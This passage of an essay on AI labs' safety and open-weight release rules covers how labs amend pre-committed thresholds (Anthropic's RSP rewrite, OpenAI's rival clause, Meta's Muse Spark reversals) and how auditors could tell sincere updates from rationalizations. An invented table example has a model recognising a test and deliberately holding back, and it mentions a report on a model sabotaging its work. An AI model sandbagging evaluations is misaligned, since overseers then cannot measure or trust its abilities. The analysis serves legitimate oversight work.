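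These researchers had chosen to pre-register and knew that anyone could compare the plan with the paper, so most of them were probably not trying to deceive. Plans are hard to write, and the more serious fault, as in the medical trials that COMPare audited, was that researchers did not disclose the changes.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that a deviation can make a study better or worse, and that readers should judge it by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. Severity is how likely the test was to expose a false claim. Validity depends on whether the test measured what it was supposed to measure and whether its assumptions held. Lakens discusses five reasons for deviating. The examples in the table are invented.

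| Reason for deviating | Example for a lab | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The testing organisation closes halfway through and another takes over | Little, if the lab chooses the replacement before anyone has seen a score |
| Error in the plan | The rule gives the limit as 50 points, but all its worked examples use 5 | Correcting the limit makes the test more severe |
| Missing information | The rule does not say how many attempts a model gets at each task | Severity falls if the lab picks the number after seeing the scores |
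| Untested assumption that proves false | The confidence interval assumes independent tasks, but half the tasks rely on the same software flaw | A better calculation makes the conclusion more valid |
| False background belief | Testers assumed the model would try its best, but it recognised the test and held back | The score no longer measures ability, so the testers have to repeat the test |

A change to a test can improve its validity but reduce its severity. Suppose that testers find, after scoring a model, that 30 of their 100 hacking tasks were broken and no model could have solved them. Dropping those tasks gives a more accurate score. But if the lab decides which tasks count as broken, and already knows which ones its model solved, a dangerous model has another way to pass. The lab can keep most of the test's severity by giving that decision to someone who has not seen the results.

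### A procedure for amendments

The imaginary lab's specimen rule already requires a dated notice with reasons, 90 days' delay, and no changes for a model under test. Experience with pre-registration suggests a fuller version:

1. The lab announces a change before anyone can know the result it will affect. If somebody at the lab already knows a relevant score, the notice states who knew what.
2. Every earlier version of the rule stays public, with its dates and a marked comparison with the version that replaced it.
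3. The notice states what the old rule would have decided about the lab's current models and any it is training, and what the new rule would decide.
4. The notice names the observation that prompted the change and the date on which the lab made it.
5. A change that makes publication easier applies only to models that the lab starts training after the notice, and never within 90 days of it.
6. A change that makes publication harder can take effect at once, but it lapses at the second review after the notice unless the lab has published evidence for it.

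Stating what the old rule would have decided takes very little effort and is probably the most useful step. If the old and new rules give the same result for every existing model, the lab gains nothing immediate from the change and outsiders can worry a little less. If the results differ only for the model that the lab is about to launch, outsiders know which decision to examine. Meta's framework of April 2026 left this step out. If Meta had added one sentence saying how the old version would have rated Muse Spark, readers would know whether Meta needed the new version to release it.

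A ninety-day delay is not long enough on its own, because a lab sees a model's scores throughout training. A rule that makes release easier should therefore apply only to models the lab has not begun to train. This means a lab with a foolish rule may have to keep a harmless model closed for most of a year, which is a real loss to the people who would have used it, but a reversible one. Rules that make release harder need less delay because the loss they risk is reversible. They should still expire, or a lab that wanted to stay closed for commercial reasons could declare an emergency and never end it.

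None of this proves that the lab's stated reason is its real one, which takes separate tests of sincerity.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

Central banks make promises of this kind too. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. Its forecasts implied that this would take about three years. Unemployment was down to 6.9% in figures published the following April.

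Employers had hired quickly while wages and output per worker hardly grew. Unemployment of 7% was supposed to indicate that the economy was close to needing higher interest rates, and it no longer did. In February 2014, while unemployment was still just above 7%, the Bank of England replaced the threshold with a broader judgement about spare capacity. It did not raise rates until November 2017.

The Bank made the change before unemployment reached the threshold and explained what it had learned. It had said from the start that 7% would prompt it to reconsider rates, not raise them automatically, so the change didn't break its promise, though this caveat also made the promise weaker. Its original guidance listed two exceptions about inflation and one about financial stability, but none for unemployment falling while the economy stayed weak. Nobody could have known in 2013 that this would happen,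 but the Bank could have allowed for it with a condition about wages. The specimen rule includes a condition of this kind, which disregards the hacking result if any model solves more than 90% of the tasks.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The best-documented case of a lab amending a safety rule is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, although it governs how the company trains models and offers them through its own servers, not whether it publishes weights. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0, which took effect the same day.

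Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, list what Anthropic dropped. Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. It had required security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights of more capable models, and it now recommends that security for the whole industry instead. It also removed its promise to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It took radiological and nuclear weapons off its list of risks without explanation.

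Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and it added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because stronger models were out before such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the argument behind all three, which is that if a careful lab pauses while others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace.

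Critics disagreed more about the broken promise than about the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka also wanted people held to account for promises they break. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

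Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit a constraint than to keep a commitment it would not follow. But they noted that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

Anthropic did well at keeping the old text, by the standards of the procedure above. Every version since 2023 is on its website with its dates. Its archive of retired safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, is better still. One entry gives the original wording of a February 2026 goal, which was to find more ways around Anthropic's safeguards than outside participants in its bug bounty could. The entry also lists the target date of 1 January 2027, how confident Anthropic had been, and the date in October when it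 finished. A lab could keep its release rules in the same form.

Anthropic did less well on timing. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which is the right time. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it had reported that its newest model did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold and that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". So it removed a requirement that it could see would soon apply. However, it had already published much of what that requirement was meant to produce, in a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

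Anthropic had changed its policy at an awkward moment before, in May 2025, the month it first put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into effect. The amended security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but the explanation would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it six months before the safeguards took effect.

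Anthropic said little about when it had learned the facts it cited for the change. To show that the strictest security was out of reach for one company, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that had been public since May 2024. Anthropic had already written in its October 2024 change log that the science of testing was too immature for some of the predictions its policy required. It also did not say which of its models the old policy would have stopped, or when. There was no delay between publishing the new version and putting it into effect. The RSP requires Anthropic only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

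### Whether Anthropic could have written a trigger

Anthropic had foreseen the problem of careless rivals. Williams and Freund trace an exception in the policy back to 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that it also pressed the US government to act.

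This was a trigger, though a loosely worded one, and Anthropic did not use it. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which careful labs pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen", but it changed the rule because it expected the trigger to be met. This could be seen as an honest amendment made in good time, or as a lab leaving a commitment before it became hard to keep. Using the exception would also have had a drawback because, as Williams and Freund point out, a lab that relies on one has a reason to argue that the lab adds little to the total risk, even when it adds a lot.

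The rewrite also reversed the default. The table compares what each policy commits Anthropic to for a model above one of the higher thresholds.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | From October 2024 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One is reaching the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Too little to tell | Full safeguards, or a pause | No commitment to delay |
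| All the close ones can argue strongly that their models are safe | Full safeguards, or a pause | Match their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| None is close | Full safeguards, or a pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that its own model is safe |

Anthropic concedes in the new policy that it often won't know which situation it is in. That makes the second row the most important, and the two policies lead to opposite results there. When a lab's rule depends on a condition about its rivals, what the rule requires when nobody knows whether the condition holds may matter more than the condition itself.

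Ambiguous test results could have been a trigger too. A lab can commit in advance that if testers cannot decide by a given date whether a model has crossed a threshold, it will treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic did this in practice when it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The political climate is harder to put into a rule, though Anthropic could have set a date by which it would reconsider its commitments if no law bound its competitors.

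### A threshold that moved and was then met

Anthropic kept amending the policy. It had promised extra measures if AI doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brought as much as two would have brought before. In April it specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in how much researchers get done. In July it narrowed the definition again, so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not suggest.

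Anthropic published a reason for each change to its policy. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on changes since the previous report, including the redefined threshold for the lab's rate of progress. Still, Anthropic was redefining that threshold while watching its own progress, which is what one would expect from a lab that wanted to avoid crossing it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then announced, in an amended share prospectus on 10 November, that it had crossed the threshold. The company based its judgment on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

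This counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but by then the declaration had much lighter consequences. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required security against theft by states, and Anthropic would have had to provide it, pause, or invoke the exception. According to Williams and Freund, one argument for the rewrite was that such heavy consequences had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. The November declaration fits that argument. It also suggests an uncomfortable trade-off, in which a lab is candid about a model reaching a threshold only when little depends on it. A release rule can avoid this by having outside testers decide whether a model has passed, as the specimen rule does.

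Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It did so by choice, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Defenders of discretion can fairly cite this, and Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. But outsiders, who had known roughly when to expect a pause under the old policy, now had to wait for Anthropic to decide.

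### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has included an exception from the start. The clause lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's risky release, on the conditions described earlier. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause.

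The clause could start a race to the bottom, in which each lab relaxes its safeguards because another one has. The requirement to stay more protective limits this. If two labs both follow the clause honestly and the first relaxes to just above the second's level, the second has no grounds to relax, because its rival's safeguards are still better than its own. But a third lab without any such rule can still lead both of them to relax almost to its level.

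Like Anthropic's 2024 exception, OpenAI's clause at least specifies the event in advance, but it is closer to a permission than a trigger. OpenAI "may" adjust by an unspecified amount, based on its own judgement about a rival whose safeguards it may know little about.

To use the clause for open weights, a lab should add the condition that only weights the public can already download count. A rival that offers a dangerous model through its own servers can repair its safeguards the following week. A lab that had relaxed its own hosted safeguards in response could then tighten them again, but a lab that had published weights could not undo the release.

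The imaginary lab might adopt a version that outsiders could check. Under this version, the lab may publish its model without waiting for the next review if outside testers find that a model anyone can download scores at least as high in both hacking and biology, with the safeguards removed from both models. The lab must publish the testers' figures 30 days before releasing the model. The permission covers that model only, and it lapses if the testers cannot reach a result. This would conflict with making publication decisions only on fixed dates, so the lab would have to limit how often it could request the comparison, perhaps to once between reviews. It would also have to count each request as another attempt at the test.

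## How an auditor could tell an update from a justification

An amendment procedure makes a lab publish its reasons on time, but those may not be the reasons it acted on. Suppose two labs stop publishing weights and both cite the same alarming biology score. One wrote a year earlier that such a score would make it stop, and the other wrote nothing. Most people would trust the first lab more, even though both cite the same evidence. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about whether that extra trust is justified.

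### Whether it matters who named the evidence first

Philosophers distinguish the results a theory predicts from those it accommodates, meaning those it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes, who called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the results usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made early.

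Colin Howson defended the same view with an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose somebody draws a ticket many times, putting it back each time, and 30% of the draws are black. The conclusion that about 30% of the tickets are black comes entirely from the draws, and the draws support it very well. Likewise, a lab could be right to close its model because of a result it had never thought about.

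Patrick Maher's example favours prediction. One person watches 99 coin flips and then writes a list of 100 outcomes that begins with those 99. Another person writes the same list before anyone flips the coin, and gets the first 99 right. Both lists give heads for the last flip, but anyone would trust the second person's more, because nobody guesses 99 flips by luck, so that person must have a method that works.

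Roger White compares a theorist to an archer who aims at the truth and may be a good or a bad shot. A theory's fit with a result is evidence of good aim if the theorist did not use that result, but not if the theorist designed the theory to fit it. White thinks prediction keeps some of this advantage even for people who know all the evidence, because nobody can tell exactly how reliable their own methods are.

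Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that it only sometimes matters whether a theory predicted the data or was built to fit them. Real data contain errors, and a theory overfits when it fits the data so closely that it fits the errors too. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers from all of it. If outsiders can inspect both theories and compare how well each balances fit against simplicity, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If they can't, her successful predictions are a sign that she did not overfit.

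An auditor wants to know whether the evidence influenced the lab's decision, and the history of that decision bears directly on this. Outsiders also can't inspect everything a lab knows, and Hitchcock and Sober think prediction counts in that situation. Keynes and Howson are still right about whether a model is dangerous, since that depends on the evidence and not on when a lab mentioned it.

Naming the evidence first also has a drawback. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that scientists who have committed to a prediction have a motive to fake or trim the data, whereas those who form their theory afterwards can fit it to whatever they find. Similarly, a lab with a registered threshold knows which score it needs. This is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests, but not to prefer explanations given after the results, because a lab that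 has already decided what it wants has a motive to tilt the evidence even without a registered threshold.

### The audit as a likelihood ratio

Here, a lab is sincere if evidence changed its decision, and a rationalizer if it decided on other grounds and then looked for evidence that fitted. Suppose a sincere lab has a 95% chance of offering a plausible reason after the decision, and a rationalizer has a 90% chance, since plausible reasons are easy to find. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a plausible reason should barely change an auditor's estimate of whether the lab is sincere.

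Suppose the lab had registered a trigger, and the evidence crossed it before the lab decided. This might happen in 60% of cases with a sincere lab and 10% with a rationalizer, a ratio of 6. The sincere lab's figure is well below 100% because labs also learn things they did not foresee, as the Bank of England did about unemployment. The rationalizer's figure is above zero because the evidence can happen to cross a trigger when the lab wanted to change its policy anyway.

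All four percentages are invented to illustrate the method. They give these results:

| Auditor's initial probability that the lab is sincere | After hearing a plausible reason | If a registered trigger was crossed first | If no registered trigger was crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 51% | 86% | 31% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% | 64% |

The last column shows that the absence of a trigger is evidence that a lab is insincere, but does not prove it. An auditor who trusted the lab beforehand should still think it more likely sincere than not.

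The ratio of 6 depends on the trigger being hard to cross by accident. If a rationalizing lab registers seven independent triggers, each with a 10% chance of being crossed, the chance of crossing at least one is 52%. If the sincere lab's figure stays at 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.15, and a crossed trigger is then only slightly better evidence of a sincere update than a plausible excuse.

An auditor can apply six tests, and a determined lab could fool any of them.

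### The order of events

The simplest test is to check that the lab registered its trigger, then obtained the result, and only then decided. A lab can cheat this test by falsely claiming to have predicted the result, which a philosopher quoted in *State of the field* compares to fabricating experimental data. Public, dated registration makes that lie difficult, but a lab can still register a trigger when it already knows what the result will be.

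American executives have done something similar with their own companies' shares. They often have important secret information, which the law forbids them to trade on. Rule 10b5-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, lets them sell while they have such information if they follow a written plan that they adopted in good faith before learning it.

Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, examined 20,595 of these plans. When the first sale came within 30 days of the plan's adoption, the shares did 2.5% worse than others in their industry over the next six months. When it came after 30 to 60 days, they did 1.5% worse. With longer gaps the pattern disappeared. Two other warning signs were plans that covered a single sale and plans under which executives sold before the company announced that quarter's results. Larcker and colleagues cautioned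 that none of this proves any particular sale was improper.

One case that did end in a conviction was that of Terren Peizer, who ran the health care company Ontrak. He adopted a plan to sell shares minutes after Ontrak's chief negotiator told him that the company's largest customer would probably leave, and he started selling on the next trading day. Six days after he adopted the plan, Ontrak announced the loss of the customer and its shares fell by more than 44%. He received 42 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*. Peizer's plan was written and dated, but prosecutors could show what he knew only because other people had told him about the customer and warned him to wait.

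In December 2022 the SEC (2022) tightened Rule 10b5-1. Executives now have to certify that they have no important nonpublic information when they adopt a plan, and they can rely on only one single-sale plan a year. Directors and officers also have to wait 90 days after adopting a plan before selling, or until two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted it, if that is later, up to a limit of 120 days (*Rule 10b5-1*, 2022).

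The waiting period changed when executives sell, but it is less clear that it stopped the abuse. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%, and that sales became less predictive of a fall in the share price. But *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) linked 158,000 sales to the plans behind them and found no decline in executives' unusual profits. It suggests that some executives moved their trades to the edge of what the rule allows. This fits a finding, noted by the consultancy CRA, that sales now cluster just after the 90 days.

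Even where behaviour improved, the rule may not have been the only cause. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) point out in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* that lawyers had been urging companies to tighten their own trading policies since 2020.

The three warning signs apply fairly well to labs. An auditor should be suspicious of a release rule that a lab adopts just before a launch, one that covers a single model, and one that it adopts after a test but before publishing the score. A fixed waiting period would work less well for labs, because an executive's inside information usually loses its value once the company reports its results, whereas a lab can keep what it knows about its model private indefinitely. A looser rule should therefore apply only to models that the lab has not begun to train.

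### Documents from the time

American courts often have to decide whether a government agency is giving its real reasons. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court held that an agency must clearly disclose the grounds on which it acted. A court can uphold the decision only on those grounds, even if the agency's lawyers later think of better ones.

Outsiders usually judge a lab's decision by whether any good reason for it exists. Courts often treat legislation and lower-court rulings the same way. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws for reasons Congress never gave, and that an appeals court can affirm a correct decision that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. This standard is enough for deciding whether a lab's decision was wise, but an auditor needs a stricter one to tell an update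 from a justification.

The Court applied that standard in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had decided to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people who had come to the United States as children. Nine months later a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo defending the decision. The Court refused to rely on most of it because her reasons bore little relation to the original ones. Nielsen could have explained the original reasons more fully or made a new decision for new reasons, but she did neither. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends the refusal.

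A lab that thinks of a better argument after it has changed its policy could publish a new decision with a new date. The auditor would then judge the new reason from that date instead of treating it as a reason for the old decision.

A lab can cheat on this test by creating the right documents. In 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. A written request did exist, but Commerce had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to make it, according to a passage of the judgment in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman that Census Citizenship Question Was Added*.

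In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to send the decision to add a citizenship question to the census back to the department. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's 2019 summary, also titled *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court found the department's stated reason reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. An auditor who finds a worrying risk assessment in a lab's files should therefore find out who asked for it and whether the lab had already chosen its policy when they did.

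Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that judges had no authority to ask whether the secretary's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons" (WRAL, *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*). Chief Justice John Roberts answered that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of review and make it an "empty ritual" (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). Alito's objection concerns the power of unelected judges over the government, so it has little force against an auditor a lab has agreed to admit.

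Courts can make an agency explain a decision properly by sending it back, but the agency may then reach the same result for a different reason. The SEC did this after losing the Chenery case in 1943, and the Court upheld its second decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. A lab that knows what it wants could likewise explain itself properly the second time without changing its decision. This limit matters more for labs because sending a decision back is pointless once the weights are published. An auditor therefore has to examine an open release before it happens, though it can examine a decision to stay closed at any time.

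### Symmetry

If a lab says it closed a model because of a high biology score, the auditor should ask what the lab would have done if the score had been low. If the lab would have closed the model anyway, the score made no difference to the decision, however accurate it was.

Executives who arrange share sales in advance can cheat by choosing which sales to cancel. They have been free to cancel a plan at any time, even when they have inside information. Larcker and colleagues describe a drug company executive who arranges to sell shares shortly before the results of a trial come out. If the executive learns that the drug works, they cancel the sale and sell later at a higher price. If the drug has failed, the sale goes ahead. Someone who looked only at the completed sales would find that every one followed the plan.

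The 2022 reform made companies disclose cancelled plans but did not forbid cancelling them. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after disclosed cancellations, which suggests that some insiders still use the trick. They could not tell whether the trick had become less common, because they had no comparable records from before the reform.

A lab is justifying its decisions rather than updating on evidence if it follows its release rule when it likes the result and amends the rule when it doesn't. To catch this, an auditor has to examine every rule the lab adopted, including the ones it dropped, and every review, including those that changed nothing.

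An auditor sees only one result for each model, so the lab can claim anything about how it would have responded to a different one. The best evidence for such a claim is an earlier case in which the result went the other way and the lab acted on it. Failing that, the decision-makers could write down what they will do at each possible score before the testers reveal the real one. A lab could still game this by setting a threshold it is certain to pass, because it would never have to do what it promised to do if the model failed.

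### Consistency across models and rivals

A reason for closing one model should also apply to other models with the same score, including rivals' models. A lab that calls its own model too dangerous to publish should be equally worried when a competitor publishes one just as capable.

Labs should still be able to change their minds. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about a broadcasting regulator's tougher policy on indecency, the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one. It must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons. Sometimes it must also address its earlier factual findings or the interests of people who relied on the old policy. This would be a fair standard for labs, because hardly any lab could prove that a new release policy was better.

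No two models are exactly alike, so a lab can usually find some difference that explains why it treated them differently. This is the overfitting problem again. Hitchcock and Sober build on a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which rewards an explanation for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

log P(data | best version of the explanation) − k

Here k is the number of parts that can be adjusted to improve the fit. Suppose a lab has made eight release decisions. One explanation is that it publishes whenever the best public model is strong enough compared with its own. This explanation has one adjustable part, the size of the gap. If it gives each actual decision a probability of 80%, it scores 8 × ln 0.8 − 1, or about −2.8. A second explanation has six special conditions and fits all eight decisions perfectly, so it scores 0 − 6, or −6. The simpler explanation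 scores higher although it fits less well.

Eight decisions are far too few to take these scores literally. The idea is still useful because an auditor can count the exceptions a lab needs to make its past decisions look consistent.

### When the evidence and the profit point different ways

A costly decision says more about a lab than a convenient one. Suppose a model fails its safety test and the lab would lose a great deal by holding it back. A sincere lab might hold it back 80% of the time and a rationalizer 10%, a ratio of 8. If holding it back cost nothing, both kinds of lab would nearly always do it and the ratio would be close to 1. (These numbers are invented too.)

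To use this test, an auditor needs an estimate of what the decision cost the lab, preferably one the lab wrote down before deciding. Otherwise a lab can claim credit for holding back a model that nobody would have bought. A lab can also make a real sacrifice early to build a reputation that will be worth more later. Anthropic's pause of 30 November 2026 presumably cost it sales, and to that extent it counts in the company's favour, but outsiders can't see how much the company gave up.

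A lab that follows its rule when little is at stake may not do so when the stakes are high. *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) found that chief executives used their trading plans more opportunistically when the sale made up a larger share of the wealth they had tied up in the company. A lab's record of faithfully applying its rule to five minor models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what the lab will do with its best one.

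### Unreported results

An auditor should compare the tests a lab reported with the full log of its attempts. That works only if the log is easy to get.

For years, the records of executives' trading plans were public but hard to obtain. Larcker and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2019, companies and executives sent the SEC 99% of the forms that showed when they had adopted a plan by post. The SEC kept the paper forms in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days, so researchers had to buy the data from a company that scanned the forms in time. This is largely why the early abuses were hard to spot. A lab that logs its tests should therefore also make the log easy for auditors to obtain.

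A lab's silence about a result can be evidence of what the result was. Suppose a lab publishes 95% of its reassuring results and 30% of its worrying ones. Silence is then 14 times as probable after a worrying result (70%) as after a reassuring one (5%). A lab may have good reasons to keep a biology result secret, but it can still show the result to an auditor.

A lab can evade this test by never producing a result. It can decline to run an evaluation that might embarrass it, or let an engineer try a few dangerous questions informally without recording a score. Fixed evaluation dates address the first problem, but probably not the second.

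### Mixed motives and honest bias

Most labs will be partly sincere and partly rationalizing. In the census case, the Court accepted that agencies typically have both stated and unstated reasons. It objected because the department's only stated reason seemed contrived. A lab that closes a model partly for safety and partly for money has done nothing wrong, but it would be more believable if it admitted the financial motive.

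When a lab had mixed motives for a decision, it helps to ask whether the lab would have decided differently without the safety evidence. Sometimes each motive would have been enough by itself, so no single one was the real reason. In that case, the auditor can report that the evidence supported the decision, but not that the lab would have decided otherwise without it.

A lab can also deceive itself. The philosopher Eric Barnes calls people "unvirtuous" endorsers if they express more confidence in a theory than their own evidence and beliefs justify, perhaps because of social pressure. Dellsén gives the example of René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect. N-rays do not exist, but Blondlot and at least some of the others seem to have believed what they reported.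 Staff whose bonuses depend on a release could likewise sincerely misread an ambiguous safety test.

Interviews and internal emails are little help, because everybody involved will sincerely repeat the official reason. Symmetry, consistency and the record of unreported results are more useful because they can show that the evidence made no difference, even if nobody lied. They also let an auditor criticise a decision without accusing anyone of dishonesty, which labs may find easier to accept.

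### Meta's two reversals

The table applies the six tests to public information about Meta's decisions to keep Muse Spark's weights closed in April 2026 and return to open weights in August.

| Test | Closing, April 2026 | Reopening, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | A rule from 2025 forbade releasing high-risk models, but Meta replaced it the day before the launch | Meta promised the weights in August and reported in October that the model had passed |
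| Documents from the time | A safety report 20 days after the launch; Wang's explanation in June | An essay on the day of the promise, with no new finding about biology |
| Symmetry | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consistency | The best open model in Meta's comparison already scored slightly higher on biological threats | Muse Wonder stayed closed, and the framework doesn't show why |
| Evidence against profit | Both favoured closing | Publishing gives up some sales but may win users and political support |
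| Unreported results | Meta published the risk rating but no reasons for changing its rule | Results in the model card; full report promised for later |

The safety explanation for the April decision has more support than a sceptic might expect. Meta's 2025 rule barred the release of high-risk models, and Muse Spark was rated high-risk before the decision. This is close to registering a trigger in advance and then crossing it.

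However, rewriting the framework with one day to spare is an extreme case of the first of the three warning signs. Zuckerberg's 2024 condition for closing a model on commercial grounds was also being met. A rationalizer could easily have left the same public record. If the probability of a rationalizer doing so was 40% instead of the 10% assumed earlier, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and an auditor who started out 50% confident that the change was an update would end at 60%. Probably both motives were at work, and either might have been enough.

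Meta kept the high-risk Muse Spark closed and released the low-risk Muse Glimmer, as it would under a symmetrical rule, which slightly favours the safety explanation. Nolan reports that Meta had trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark, a technique called distillation, so Meta was willing to publish a model derived from the closed one once it had rated the result as safe. But Glimmer runs on a laptop and was worth much less as a product, so the commercial explanation also accounts for both decisions.

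The August reversal looks more like a change of strategy than a response to new evidence about danger. The reason Zuckerberg gave concerned Meta's new department, not biological risk. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to reassure investors, gain support from users and the government, and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica called the plan another reboot of a struggling strategy. These are journalists' interpretations, but nothing in Meta's account contradicts them.

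Meta met part of the standard set in *FCC v. Fox*. It made clear that it was changing course and gave reasons, but it did not address its own earlier finding about biological risk, which Wang had cited in June.

The safety test that Meta reported in October doesn't fill this gap, because it concerned whether one model could be released and came after Meta had promised to publish that model. The test may still have been a real obstacle to release. The extra safety training could explain why the weights came out later than promised, but so could the time it normally takes to ship a large model. Publishing was not obviously a sacrifice either, since the licence still lets Meta charge the largest hosting companies.

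The public evidence can't settle several questions that matter for both decisions:

- what Meta's executives knew about Muse Spark's biology results when they approved the new framework
- whether they would have published the weights in April if those results had been reassuring
- whether Muse Spark 1.2 was high-risk before safeguards, and what had changed if it was
- whether Meta would have broken its August promise if the model had failed in September

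An auditor could answer the first and third questions, and perhaps the others, from dated drafts of the framework, the log of test runs and the minutes of the release decisions. An outsider can get these records only if Meta hands them over or a law requires it to. Even without sharing them, Meta could make its next decision much easier to judge by stating now which test results would lead it to publish Muse Wonder and which would not.

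## What would make labs commit and who could check

If a lab announced which test results would make it publish its best model, it would give up some freedom and want something in return. It would also need an outsider to confirm that it had kept its word, or the announcement would earn it little trust.

### What a lab gains and what it gives up

Companies that build products on open weights need to know whether the next version will be open too. Those that had built on Llama learned in April 2026 that its successor was closed, and they had only Zuckerberg's promise that some later models would be open. A dated rule would have let them plan. Governments are also an audience for such a rule. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.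 An auditor can do more for a lab's reputation if the lab has a definite rule to audit.

Labs that sell their models have more to lose from the specimen rule, which requires a lab to publish a model that is barely ahead of the best downloadable one. A rival could release a strong open model just before the testers choose their baseline, which might force the lab to give away a model it was selling. The forced release would do little extra harm, since an equivalent would already be public, but the lab's investors could still lose money. A lab that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta did when it published Llama, has less to lose.

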